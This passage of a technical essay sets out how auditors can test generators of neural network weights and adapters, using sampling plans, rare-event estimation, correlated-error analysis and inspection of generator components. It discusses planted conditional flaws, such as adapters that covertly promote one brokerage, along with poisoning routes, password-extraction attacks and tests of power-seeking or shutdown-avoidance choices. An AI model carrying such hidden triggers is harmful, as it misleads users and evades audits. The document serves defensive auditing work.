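| 1 in 200 | 92% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 97% |

Stratifying helps when some strata are rare, because a rare stratum gets as many tests as a common one. To match the 97% in the middle row with random draws, the auditor would need about 6,900 networks. If all the strata are equally common, stratifying hardly helps.

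Twenty languages and ten document types make 200 strata. Testing five networks per stratum is enough only if the flaw is common within its stratum. If it affects a tenth of the networks there, five tests have a 41% chance of catching it, and the auditor needs 29 per stratum, or 5,800 in all, to reach 95%. Dividing each stratum into five ranges of document length raises the number of strata to 1,000.

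If a flaw is unrelated to the auditor's strata, an auditor who tests five networks from each stratum is no more likely to find it than one who tests 1,000 random networks. For example, a flaw that depends on a document's tone may be about equally common in every language and document type. Stratified testing can do much worse if the flaw is confined to a large stratum. Suppose English business documents make up half of all requests, and 1% of the networks generated from them are flawed. With 1,000 random networks, the auditor finds the flaw 99% of the time. With five from each stratum, the auditor tests only five networks generated from English business documents and finds the flaw 5% of the time. An auditor who isn't sure the flaw follows the strata should therefore choose some of the networks at random from all requests.

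To estimate an overall failure rate from a stratified sample, the auditor also has to weight each stratum's failure rate by that stratum's share of real requests. Otherwise, a rare stratum counts as much as a common one.

### Searching for bad networks

When a flaw is confined to rare conditions, nearly all randomly drawn networks are sound, so an auditor can search for bad ones instead. The auditor generates a network and measures how close it comes to failing, for example by the probability it gives to a forbidden answer. The auditor then changes the condition slightly, generates another network, and keeps the change if the new network is closer to failing. At 1.2 seconds per attempt, one GPU could try 72,000 conditions in a day. A search with access to the generator's internals can be even more efficient.

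If the search finds a network that does something intolerable, the auditor can reject the generator at once. But the result doesn't show how common such networks are. Jones and colleagues warn that optimization can turn up behavior too rare to occur in practice. With Text-to-LoRA, for instance, a search would soon find that descriptions of the wrong task produce bad adapters, but few customers would submit one. The warning matters less if customers may be hostile, because an attacker can run the same search and use what it finds repeatedly, however rarely ordinary requests would produce it.

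A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Jones and colleagues note that an optimizer can get stuck or look in the wrong place, and Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the space of inputs may be too large to search thoroughly enough for confidence. The search also relies on a score that worsens gradually as the condition approaches a bad one. If a flaw appears only when a document contains one exact phrase, similar phrases may not change the score.

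In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) hope to find methods that estimate a model's failure rate without finding a failure. Their extreme example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled number. Nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate because all outputs are about equally likely.

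### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets an auditor estimate how common failures are from a targeted search. The auditor tests the suspect conditions more often than they would occur in real use, then gives each failure found under them a smaller weight to compensate.

Suppose scanned contracts make up one request in 1,000, and an auditor suspects that they trigger a flaw. The auditor generates 500 test networks from contracts and 500 from requests drawn at random from ordinary use. If 50 of the contract networks fail and none of the others do, the auditor weights each failure by the contracts' share of real use divided by their share of the sample, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated prevalence of the flaw is then 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. With random draws alone, the auditor would need about 30,000 networks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

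Drawing half the sample in the ordinary way protects the auditor against a bad guess. If the flaw has nothing to do with contracts, the audit is still about as good as a random sample of half the size, and no failure gets a weight much above 2. Without those ordinary draws, a failure outside the suspect group would be very unlikely to appear, and if one did, its large weight would dominate the estimate.

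To calculate the weights, the auditor has to know how probable each condition is in real use and in the sample. This is easy when the auditor picks conditions from a log of real requests and sets the odds of picking each one, but much harder when a search generates new documents, because nobody knows how likely a customer is to submit them.

Wu and Hilton tested the approach on inputs to three small language models, with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or Spanish words, and drew each token independently so that they could calculate the probability of every input. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token first. For each model and kind of text, they chose 256 tokens for which this happened on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs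 (2^32), then allowed each method 65,536 runs (2^16). Plain sampling would rarely produce the event in that many runs.

One of the importance-sampling methods measures how much each token in each position pushes the model toward the target, then samples the helpful tokens more often. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk toward promising inputs, so it can also find helpful combinations of tokens. Both gave better estimates than the alternatives, the first on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

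The main alternative needed no failing input. It split the model's final activation on each ordinary input into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This produced about four billion artificial activations from 65,536 real ones, and the estimate was the share of these that would make the model choose the target. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling. More recently, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) demonstrated a method that needs no samples and is substantially more efficient than sampling, though so far only for simple networks with random, untrained weights.

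The ranking of these methods depends on how the evaluator scores errors. Wu and Hilton's score penalizes underestimates more, so an estimate ten times too low gets almost five times the penalty of one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an auditor would not have those rates. They repeated the comparison on the same data with a score that allows zeros, and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events, which would give an auditor no more information than an ordinary clean sample.

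Parulekar and Liu also tried splitting, a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, five steps reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, splitting did better than the recombination method on two of the models and about the same on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because its estimates tend to be too high. An auditor deciding whether to accept a generator will probably prefer overestimates to underestimates.

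Other methods estimate how often a model gives a bad answer to one fixed question. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations in the direction that separates harmful from harmless examples. They sample answers from this version and weight each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. They report that this matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, so 500 answers can measure a rate of about one in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the second model by repeatedly shifting sampling toward unfinished answers that look likely to end badly.

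The method that best suits generated adapters may be the one in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026). It exaggerates the difference between a model before and after fine-tuning until a rare failure becomes common. From about 1,000 labeled answers at that point, it calculates how fast the failure rate changes with the amount of exaggeration, then extrapolates back to the real model. An auditor of generated adapters already has the two models this requires, the base model with and without the adapter. An earlier version of the idea, in Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also extrapolates from a less safe variant. Reichherzer and colleagues tested their method only with ordinary fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B, mainly on short pieces of code. For 37 of 41 failure rates, some as low as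 a few in 100,000, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate they counted directly.

The same experiments show a weakness of importance sampling. On one programming task, the exaggerated model's failures were all different from the real model's, and weighting them gave a failure rate about 77 times too low. Extrapolating from the same answers gave a rate only 31% too high, but on another task extrapolation gave a rate about eight times too low.

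These last methods reduce the work of measuring r for a given network and question, but they don't help the auditor find the rare network that has the flaw. Suppose one network in 1,000 has a flaw that shows in one of every 100,000 of its answers to a known question. An audit that takes one answer from each network needs 300 million answers. If 1,000 labeled answers were enough to measure the rate in each network, the audit would need about three million labeled answers, plus some unlabeled ones. It would still have to test 2,995 networks, the same number as in the zero-failure table.

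### Extrapolating from the worst networks

A test that records only pass or fail discards information, because some networks that pass come much closer to failing than others. Jones and colleagues use the results that came closest to failure to forecast failures in a deployment far larger than the test.

For each input, the method measures the probability p_e that the model produces the bad behavior and converts it to a score ψ = −log(−log p_e), which rises with the probability. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions. Extending the line predicts the scores of rarer inputs.

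For a generator, the inputs would be conditions, and p_e would be the probability that the resulting network gives a bad answer to some fixed question. Suppose p_e is one in a million for the network at the top 1% mark and one in 10,000 at the top 0.1% mark. A straight line in ψ means that each tenfold step in rarity multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Here the exponent goes from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds, so the next two are about −2.7 and −1.8. The auditor would therefore expect the worst network in 10,000 to give the bad answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60, even though a test of 1,000 networks might never have produced it.

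Jones and colleagues first tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written requests for each. They used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, and in 72% across all the sizes they tried. It was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

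Their second experiment is closer to an audit of a generator, because it varied the assistant's setup instead of the user's request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that turn a general model into a medical or sales assistant, for example. The researchers then gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. They also forecast what share of the system prompts would make the model prefer the misaligned choice, using only test sets in which none did. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11. That is imprecise, but finding no failures in a sample gives only an upper limit on the share. The experiment covered system prompts and multiple-choice questions,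 and generated weights could behave differently.

The method works when the test already contains milder cases of the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum show that it can fail badly when the worst cases are a separate, rare kind. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimized to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the forecast was too low. With real prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, the forecast also underestimated the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word, for all eleven models they tried.

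Many conditional flaws are probably of this separate kind. If a generator inserts a recommendation for one brokerage only into adapters made from a certain bank's documents, its other adapters may give no sign of it. A line fitted to the ten worst scores among those other adapters would then not predict the flaw. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can predict the rare scores if the common ones carry little information about them, so they retrain the model to make its worst cases follow the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. But the training data included the optimized attacks, and they tested the retrained model only on kinds of prompt covered in training. To retrain a generator this way, a developer would need examples of the rare conditions, and would then already know which conditions to test.

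## What testing each network separately cannot show

Under the sampling plans described so far, the auditor passes or fails each network separately and then counts the failures. This can reveal a universal flaw if the test inputs trigger it. But the auditor can't tell from these results whether two networks failed for the same reason, or learn about properties of the group, such as whether nearly all the networks are copies of one another.

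An auditor who keeps every network's answers and weights can recover much of this by comparing the networks, often without further testing. But only new inputs can expose a flaw that the test inputs never trigger.

### Two networks with the same score

Suppose an auditor tests every network from a generator on the same 10,000 inputs and requires 99% accuracy. Each network makes 50 errors, so it scores 99.5% and passes. If the errors are independent, two networks share 50 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.25 errors on average. If the generator has given both networks the same weakness, they may share all 50, but each still scores 99.5%.

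Whether networks make the same errors matters when they are used to check one another. Suppose a company takes a majority vote of three networks on yes-or-no questions, and each network is wrong on 0.5% of the inputs. If their errors are independent, at least two of the three are wrong on 3 × 0.005² × 0.995 + 0.005³ of the inputs, or about 0.0075%. If their errors are identical, the vote is still wrong on 0.5% of the inputs.

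Adding more voters may not solve the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that correlated errors keep the error rate of a majority vote above a minimum, however many models vote. In its model, each voter has a hidden score that determines whether it errs, and these scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the minimum in this example is about 0.013%, so an unlimited number of such networks would err more often than three independent ones.

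Shared errors also increase the number of customers that a single input can harm. If 1,000 customers have one network each and the errors are independent, each input fools about five networks. If the errors are identical, 50 inputs fool all 1,000 networks and the other inputs fool none. The total number of errors is the same, but an attacker who finds one of those 50 inputs can use it against every customer.

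To tell the two cases apart, the auditor gives every network the same inputs and makes a table with a row for each input and a column for each network. Even two columns are informative, because if errors were independent, only about one pair of networks in 500 would share three or more. With 1,000 columns, the auditor can detect even a weakness that affects a small share of the networks. An input that 20 of them get wrong would appear by chance in fewer than one audit in 100.

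### Keys that looked sound

Cryptographers found this problem in 2012 with a different kind of generator. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and it is secure only if nobody can work out the primes. Two research teams, one around Nadia Heninger and the other around Arjen Lenstra, each collected millions of public keys from the internet. A weak key could have the right length and encrypt and decrypt correctly, and factoring its product directly was infeasible.

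Each key contained the product of two primes, and some keys shared one prime with another key. Euclid's algorithm finds the common factor of two such products almost instantly. Dividing each product by the shared prime then reveals the other prime, which breaks both keys. Lenstra's team found that about two in every 1,000 of the products they collected offered no security. Heninger's team traced many weak keys to routers, firewalls and similar devices that had generated their keys before collecting enough randomness.

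Comparing keys was so effective partly because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of keys, and the same is true of generated networks. Suppose a generator that takes random noise can produce only 100,000 different networks, all equally likely. A sample of 1,000 contains 499,500 pairs, so the auditor should find about five pairs of identical networks, and has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If all the networks work well, testing the same 1,000 separately would give no sign of this repetition.

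### When shared errors point to the generator

Two networks can fail on the same input without sharing a flaw that the generator caused. The question may be hard, or the answer key may be wrong. Generated adapters also share a base model, so they will inherit many of the same errors from it.

Even models trained separately by different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. The overlap was greater between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models.

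In one pair that stood out, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. No one could have detected this agreement from the two models' accuracy scores.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares the errors of nine models from seven families on the same 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged how one sentence in each pair relates to the other, and 100 people had also labeled the pairs. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Under the same correction as for clustered samples, the nine models are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically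 Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a similar loss, with five models equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

Hard questions explain only a little of the overlap in the judges' errors in Kohli's main test. Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed, then simulated independent judges with the same error rates in each group. The real majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than the simulated one, and difficulty accounted for 7% of that gap, or 14% with finer groups. This method may underestimate the effect of difficulty, because questions that people find easy can be hard for language models.

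Question difficulty matters more when the answers come from a single model. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated samples from one model, and attributes them to differences in how hard the questions are for that model. Generated networks that differ only slightly from their base would probably show the same pattern, even if the generator added no flaw.

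The auditor therefore needs something to compare the overlap with, such as the base model and a few adapters trained in the ordinary way for the same conditions. If these fail on the same inputs, the cause is probably the base model or the test. If only the generated networks fail, the cause is probably the generator.

Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this in a comparison of 38 models. For each pair, they use the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide, and count only the agreement beyond that. An auditor who applies this correction should take the reference models from outside the generator, because if they come from the generator and all its networks share a flaw, the correction will remove the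 agreement that the flaw causes.

The test procedure can create patterns too. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable structure in one model's errors across questions when each answer was drawn independently. Structure appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. To avoid these effects, the auditor can give every network the same questions but use a new seed for each answer, vary the worked examples, and rotate the answer options.

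An average correlation doesn't show where the networks' failures overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) distinguishes between models that fail together on all kinds of items and models that fail together only on a vulnerable subgroup of items. For a generator, the vulnerable subgroup may be a set of conditions rather than items, so the auditor should also sort the failures by the condition used to generate each network.

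### Blind spots in a repeated test

If a test never triggers a flaw, its sensitivity s is zero, and so is the chance of finding the flaw, however many networks the auditor tests. Comparing the networks' answers doesn't help either, because the answers are all correct on the test's inputs.

The format of a test's questions can hide errors. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 1,042 legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on written answers. The two scales are not directly comparable, but only about half of the legal norms cited in the written answers were correct, and multiple-choice answers don't include citations.

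Scoring can also miss errors that the networks share with the model judging them. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, they overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The effect was larger for some models from the judge's own developer. An auditor who scores generated networks with a relative of their base model should expect the same problem. A panel of judges only partly solves it. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

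Tabulating errors requires asking every network the same questions, but finding a rare flaw that all the networks share, such as the one in the brokerage example, calls for asking each network different ones. The auditor can do both by giving each network 100 common questions and 100 new random ones, which doubles the testing time. The new questions don't help if they have the same format, the same judge and the same kind of conditions behind them as the common ones.

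### Sorting Doc-to-LoRA's failures by document

Doc-to-LoRA illustrates a blind spot in the conditions. People may want to give the generator a document that contradicts what the base model learned in training, such as a corrected fact or a changed regulation. In *The Override Gap*, Cheng, Shi and Li (2026) tested the published generators on such documents.

The researchers first used documents about invented companies, people and treaties. With Gemma as the base model, the generated networks answered 96.7% of 245 questions correctly. An auditor who tested only these networks would have found few errors. They then wrote documents that contradicted 72 facts, for example by moving the capital of France to Lyon. On 194 questions about these facts, the networks gave the document's answer only 53% of the time.

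Even a test made of facts that contradict what the base model learned can miss the problem. The generated networks scored 92.8% on 500 questions from CounterFact, an established set of altered facts. Cheng and colleagues attribute the high score to the base model's weak knowledge of the original facts.

The failures clustered by document. The test included two or three wordings of the question about each fact. The network got every wording right for 32 of the 72 facts, got every wording wrong for 26, and had mixed results for only 14. So the outcome depended mostly on the fact and the document, and the 194 questions provide less evidence than 194 independent ones would.

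The researchers had graded the facts by hand as lightly, moderately or deeply established, and accuracy was 58%, 56% and 46% respectively. With only 60 to 70 questions in each grade, these differences could easily be due to chance. They then sorted the same questions by the probability that the base model, without any adapter, gave to the answer it had originally learned. Accuracy was 68% in the quarter where this probability was lowest and 16% in the quarter where it was highest. Sorting by how common the answer's words are in English produced a gap of only 11 points.

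Testing one network could not have revealed this pattern, because each document contradicted a single fact. The auditor would have seen that the network gave the wrong capital of France, but not what it had in common with a network that gave the wrong formula for water.

The pattern suggested a cause. A language model gives every possible next word a score before it chooses one. Call the base model's preference for its old answer the prior margin, meaning the score of the old answer minus the score of the document's answer. Call the amount by which the adapter shifts this difference toward the document the adapter margin. The document's answer beats the old one when

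adapter margin > prior margin

Cheng and colleagues argue that the generator's training documents did not contradict the base model, so training never taught it to produce a stronger adapter when the base model's prior was stronger. They first describe the adapter margin as roughly constant, but in their measurements its standard deviation is 1.6 times its mean. They then make the weaker claim that the adapter margin doesn't depend on the prior margin. This is enough for their explanation, because the adapter would still fail to override the prior most often where the prior is strongest.

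This inequality correctly predicted the result on all 194 questions, which is supposedly their strongest evidence, but we can learn almost nothing about the cause from this match. They calculate the adapter margin from the scores with and without the adapter, so by simple algebra it exceeds the prior margin exactly when the document's answer ends up with a higher score than the old one.

Strengthening the adapter gave better evidence. When the researchers scaled it up in the quarter of layers where it was largest, accuracy on the deeply established facts rose from 46% at normal strength to 61% at 1.75 times and 77% at three times that strength. The choice of layers also mattered. In a smaller test with 30 questions, multiplying the adapter by 1.75 in those layers raised accuracy from 23% to 43%, while doing the same in a random quarter of layers raised it to 31%.

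The results with Mistral as the base model fit the explanation less well. Accuracy was between 55% and 59% in the three groups with weaker priors, then fell to 19% in the group with the strongest. This looks more like a threshold than a steady decline, but the last group had only 16 questions, so the pattern may not be reliable.

Comparing the generated networks with their teacher, the base model with the document in its prompt, shows how much of the problem comes from the generator. As the teacher, Gemma gave the document's answer to only 64% of the questions about deeply established facts. A perfect imitation would also have failed on more than a third of them, so the teacher can explain much of Gemma's failure. It can explain little of Mistral's, because Mistral as the teacher followed the document on 98% of 60 questions, while its generated adapters did so on only 56% of the full set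 of conflicts.

Cheng and colleagues propose two fixes that don't require retraining the generator. Selective Layer Boosting multiplies the adapter by 1.75 in the quarter of layers where it is largest. Conflict-Aware Internalization first asks the base model the question without the adapter. If the answer doesn't sound uncertain, the system doubles the adapter's strength in a third of the layers. With Gemma, this second method raised accuracy on deeply established facts to 71% and left accuracy on invented facts at 97%. The check probably contributes little, because it triggers the boost on almost every question.

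The stronger adapter made Gemma worse at answering unrelated questions. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, Gemma scored 31.5% without an adapter, 28.0% with the normal one and 20.2% with Conflict-Aware Internalization. The researchers brought the score back to 31.2% by skipping the adapter when the question and the document have no content words in common. An auditor who retested the system with the stronger adapter only on conflicting documents would have seen the improvement but not the drop on unrelated questions.

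### Networks copied from the training data

Auditors can also compare the weights themselves, so the result doesn't depend on which questions they ask. In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared weights to test whether four generators that learn from a collection of already trained networks were producing new ones. Earlier work had judged these generators mainly by how well their networks performed, which was often about as well as conventionally trained networks.

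The table gives the average distance from a generated network to the training network with the closest weights. A distance means little by itself, so the table also gives the average distance from a training network to its own nearest neighbor in the training set.

| Generator | What its networks do | From a training network to the nearest other one | From a generated network to the nearest training network |
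|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | Recognize house numbers | 50.0 | 8.1 |
| G.pt | Recognize handwritten digits | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| HyperDiffusion | Represent 3D shapes of airplanes | 109.5 | 7.0 |
| p-diff | Classify photographs | 0.3 | 5.4 |

For the first three generators, the generated networks were closer to the training networks than the training networks were to one another. This was clearest for HyperDiffusion, where over 94% of the generated networks lay within a distance of 10 of some training network, while no two training networks lay within 50 of each other.

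The p-diff result looks like an exception only because its 300 training networks came from consecutive steps of a single training run and were nearly identical. When Zeng and colleagues trained 20 networks from scratch with different random seeds, each was about 44 away from its nearest neighbor, much farther than the 5.4 for p-diff.

Measuring the distance between weights can also miss copies. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the position of the weights but not what the network does. G.pt's training data included reordered networks, so the researchers tried every possible reordering before picking the closest match.

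They next checked whether the networks behaved alike. Networks from Hyper-Representations made the same prediction as their nearest training network on 98.5% of test images, while training networks agreed with their nearest neighbors on only 75.6%. For G.pt, the corresponding figures were 98.2% and 97.9%, but agreement is less informative when all the networks are accurate.

For this reason the researchers also compared which inputs two networks got wrong. They divided the number that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. In the earlier example with 50 errors per network, this overlap is about 0.25% if the errors are independent and 100% if they are identical. They measured a generated network's novelty by its highest overlap with any training network, where a lower overlap means a more novel network.

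A network can make errors that the training networks don't make simply because it is worse. As a baseline, Zeng and colleagues added random noise to training networks until their errors were about as new as those of the generated networks. If a generator had learned to make useful new networks, its networks should have been more accurate than these noisy copies. For Hyper-Representations and G.pt, the noisy copies were often at least as accurate. For HyperDiffusion, a similar comparison of 3D shapes found no significant difference.

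The p-diff networks did beat the noisy copies, so the researchers tried two more simple methods. One averaged the weights of 16 randomly chosen training networks. The other drew each weight from a bell curve fitted to that weight's values in the training set. Both methods gave networks with about the same accuracy and novelty as p-diff's. This suggests that p-diff mostly blends its training networks. Blending often raises accuracy, which would also explain why p-diff's networks outperformed the ones it learned from.

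If a generator copies its training networks, a flaw in one of them will probably reappear in the copies. But the auditor can then test the training networks directly instead of sampling from an unlimited supply of generated ones. Zeng and colleagues matched 20,000 networks generated by HyperDiffusion to their nearest training networks, and all but 129 of the 2,749 training networks had at least one match. Testing the whole training set would therefore cover most of what the generator produces, although a few generated networks were of poor quality and didn't closely resemble any training network.

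The study didn't cover hypernetworks such as Doc-to-LoRA, which are trained on text and not on finished networks. It is more relevant to the version of Text-to-LoRA that was trained to reproduce nine existing adapters. An auditor who compares adapters should compare the products BA instead of A and B separately, because many pairs of A and B give the same update.

For a document generator, the auditor can generate adapters from both training documents and new ones, and look for a new document whose adapter is unusually close to that of an unrelated training document. A close match might mean that the generator has ignored much of the new document. The auditor can then ask each network about the other's document. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar check by giving Doc-to-LoRA unrelated texts, such as a passage on bonsai, and then asking about the altered facts from their main test. The networks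 gave the altered answer to only one of 30 questions, which suggests that the altered answers in the main test came from the documents.

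## How to inspect the generator itself

An auditor can look for the cause of a systematic flaw in the generator itself, ideally starting with the steps that take the least effort and cover the most networks. The auditor first reads about the training data and objective. The next steps are to examine the encoder that processes the condition, the components that every generated network shares, the components that depend on the condition, and finally the limits on what the generator can produce. The Internalizer is a good worked example because Devine and colleagues published its equations.

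### Training data and objective

The Internalizer was trained on a single task. The generator made an adapter from a document, and training adjusted the generator until the adapted model could predict the document's text after the fixed instruction "Reproduce the document." The documents were English-language PDFs.

An auditor can use each gap in this training recipe to predict a possible failure. The training included no ordinary questions, so it did not penalize changes to how the model answers them. A generated network might recite its document when the user asks about something else, or comply with a dangerous request that the base model would refuse. Asking a few networks a few dozen questions would show whether either problem is common.

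The training also had no examples where the model should withhold part of a document. In the last stages, tokens the adapted model got wrong counted 2.5 times as much as tokens it got right, and the hardest tokens are often names and numbers. An adapter made from a personnel file will therefore probably reveal salaries to anyone who asks. Whether that is a flaw depends on who can use the network.

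Training data also show where someone could have planted a flaw. In the Internalizer's exercise the correct answer is always the document itself, so a malicious PDF can't easily teach the generator to add something the document doesn't contain. Doc-to-LoRA is more exposed because it was trained on separate questions and answers. An auditor who suspects the brokerage flaw could search those answers for the names of brokerages. Devine and colleagues plan to fine-tune the Internalizer on questions and answers too, which would expose it in the same way.

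### What the encoder keeps

Like Doc-to-LoRA, the Internalizer compresses the base model's activations into a fixed number of vectors. It works on chunks of at most 512 tokens and produces 256 vectors of 1,536 numbers for each layer. A second stage reduces these to 48 vectors per layer, one for each adapter row that the chunk contributes.

Because the system encodes each chunk independently, a passage can lose context that determines its meaning. Suppose one chunk ends with "None of the following claims is true" and the next chunk lists the claims. The system generates the second chunk's part of the adapter from the list alone. Each chunk carries a tag with its position in the document, so the generated network may still connect the two. An auditor should still test documents like this early.

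The auditor can also test the encoder without testing any generated network. Every later step uses only the encoder's vectors, so two documents that give the same vectors give the same adapter. The auditor can change "must" to "must not" in a contract and measure how far the 48 vectors move in each layer. If they move much less than they do after a change of font or spacing, the networks generated from the two contracts will probably behave alike. A large movement is less informative, since the later steps may still discard the difference.

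This test takes one pass through the base model and the encoder for each version of the document, so an auditor can run it on thousands of pairs. Good edits to test are those that greatly change a text's meaning but keep most of its words, such as negations, swapped names, and misplaced decimal points.

### The block that every adapter shares

Each Internalizer adapter contains a block of rank 16 that does not depend on the document. The generator starts from a vector for each row of the block,

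u = q + f(t) + T

where q is a learned vector for that row, f(t) encodes how deep the layer lies in the base model, and T is a learned correction for that layer of that particular base model. It then turns u into a row of A and a row of B in the same way as for the other blocks. Nothing in the formula comes from the document, so for a given base model the block is identical in every adapter.

This block is the same in every adapter the generator produces, so the auditor needs to examine it only once. The auditor can add the block alone to the base model, without any document, and ask the resulting network many questions. If the network recommends a particular brokerage, every network the generator produces probably has the same flaw, and the auditor can confirm this by testing a few networks generated from real documents.

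A clean result is weaker evidence, because in training the block always appeared alongside at least one block from a document, and the two may cause a problem only in combination. To check for this, the auditor can generate a few dozen complete adapters, remove the shared block from each, and compare the networks' answers with and without it. If the same change appears regardless of the document's content, it comes from the shared block.

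The shared block accounts for half the rank of an adapter made from a one-chunk document, but only a ninth of the rank when the document has eight chunks. If the shared block causes a flaw, the flaw may be clearest in adapters made from short documents.

Many generators have no separate block of this kind, but most have an equivalent. If the last layer computes the weights as Wh + b, where h is a vector that depends on the condition, b is the same for every network. The auditor can also average h over many conditions and examine the resulting network.

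Some generator components are used for more than one base model. Most of the Internalizer's parameters belong to a trunk that Devine and colleagues first trained on five small models of one to three billion parameters. They then froze a trunk of this kind and trained only thin new input and output layers for DeepSeek v4 Flash. On documents of 64 tokens, the adapted model predicted over 90% of tokens correctly. If so much ability carries over, flaws in the trunk may too. A clean audit of the trunk would also be reusable, but only while the trunk's weights stay the same. For the final version, they retrained the trunk together with the new layers, so an audit of the earlier trunk would not cover that version.

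### The blocks that depend on the document

A document with k chunks adds k more blocks to the adapter. In each matrix that the adapter modifies, the total change is a simple sum,

ΔW = α (change from the shared block + change from chunk 1 + … + change from chunk k)

where α is a fixed number. Each chunk's term depends only on that chunk and its tag. To understand how the generator turns text into weights, the auditor can therefore study passages of up to 512 tokens instead of whole documents.

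The sum also helps to explain failures. If a network made from an eight-chunk document gives a dangerous answer, the auditor can remove one chunk's block at a time and ask the question again. After eight tests, the auditor may know which passage is responsible. This won't always work, because the blocks add up in the weights but their effects on the answer don't. For example, if either of two passages is enough to cause the failure, removing only one won't prevent it.

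The generator multiplies each row of B by a learned factor, and a small table of these factors shows which layers it can affect. All the factors were zero when training began. If a factor is still close to zero, its row has little effect for any document, provided the bound in the next part is also small. The auditor can start with the layers with the largest factors.

### How large a change any document can cause

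In the Internalizer, even a strange document cannot produce an enormous change in the weights. Devine and colleagues do not state a limit on the change, but one follows from their equations.

To make a row of A, the generator scales its vector to length 1, which gives û. It then computes

row = s · E · SiLU(Mû)

where M and E are fixed matrices and s is the learned factor for that row. SiLU multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1, so it never makes a vector longer. Write ‖M‖ for the largest factor by which M can stretch any vector. Since û has length 1, Mû has length at most ‖M‖, and so does SiLU(Mû). Multiplying by E stretches it by at most ‖E‖. Therefore

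length of row ≤ |s| · ‖E‖ · ‖M‖

For example, if ‖M‖ = 3, ‖E‖ = 2 and s = 0.1, no document can produce a row longer than 0.6. The rows of B have a bound of the same form, with their own factors and matrices. Standard software can calculate these numbers from the generator's weights without running the generator.

Multiplying the limits for matching rows of A and B and adding the products gives a limit on the total change to a matrix. This limit is a fixed amount for the shared block plus a fixed amount for each chunk. Ordinary LoRA software divides the change by the rank, but the Internalizer does not. A document with 32 chunks can therefore change the weights up to about four times as much as one with eight, the most chunks used in training.

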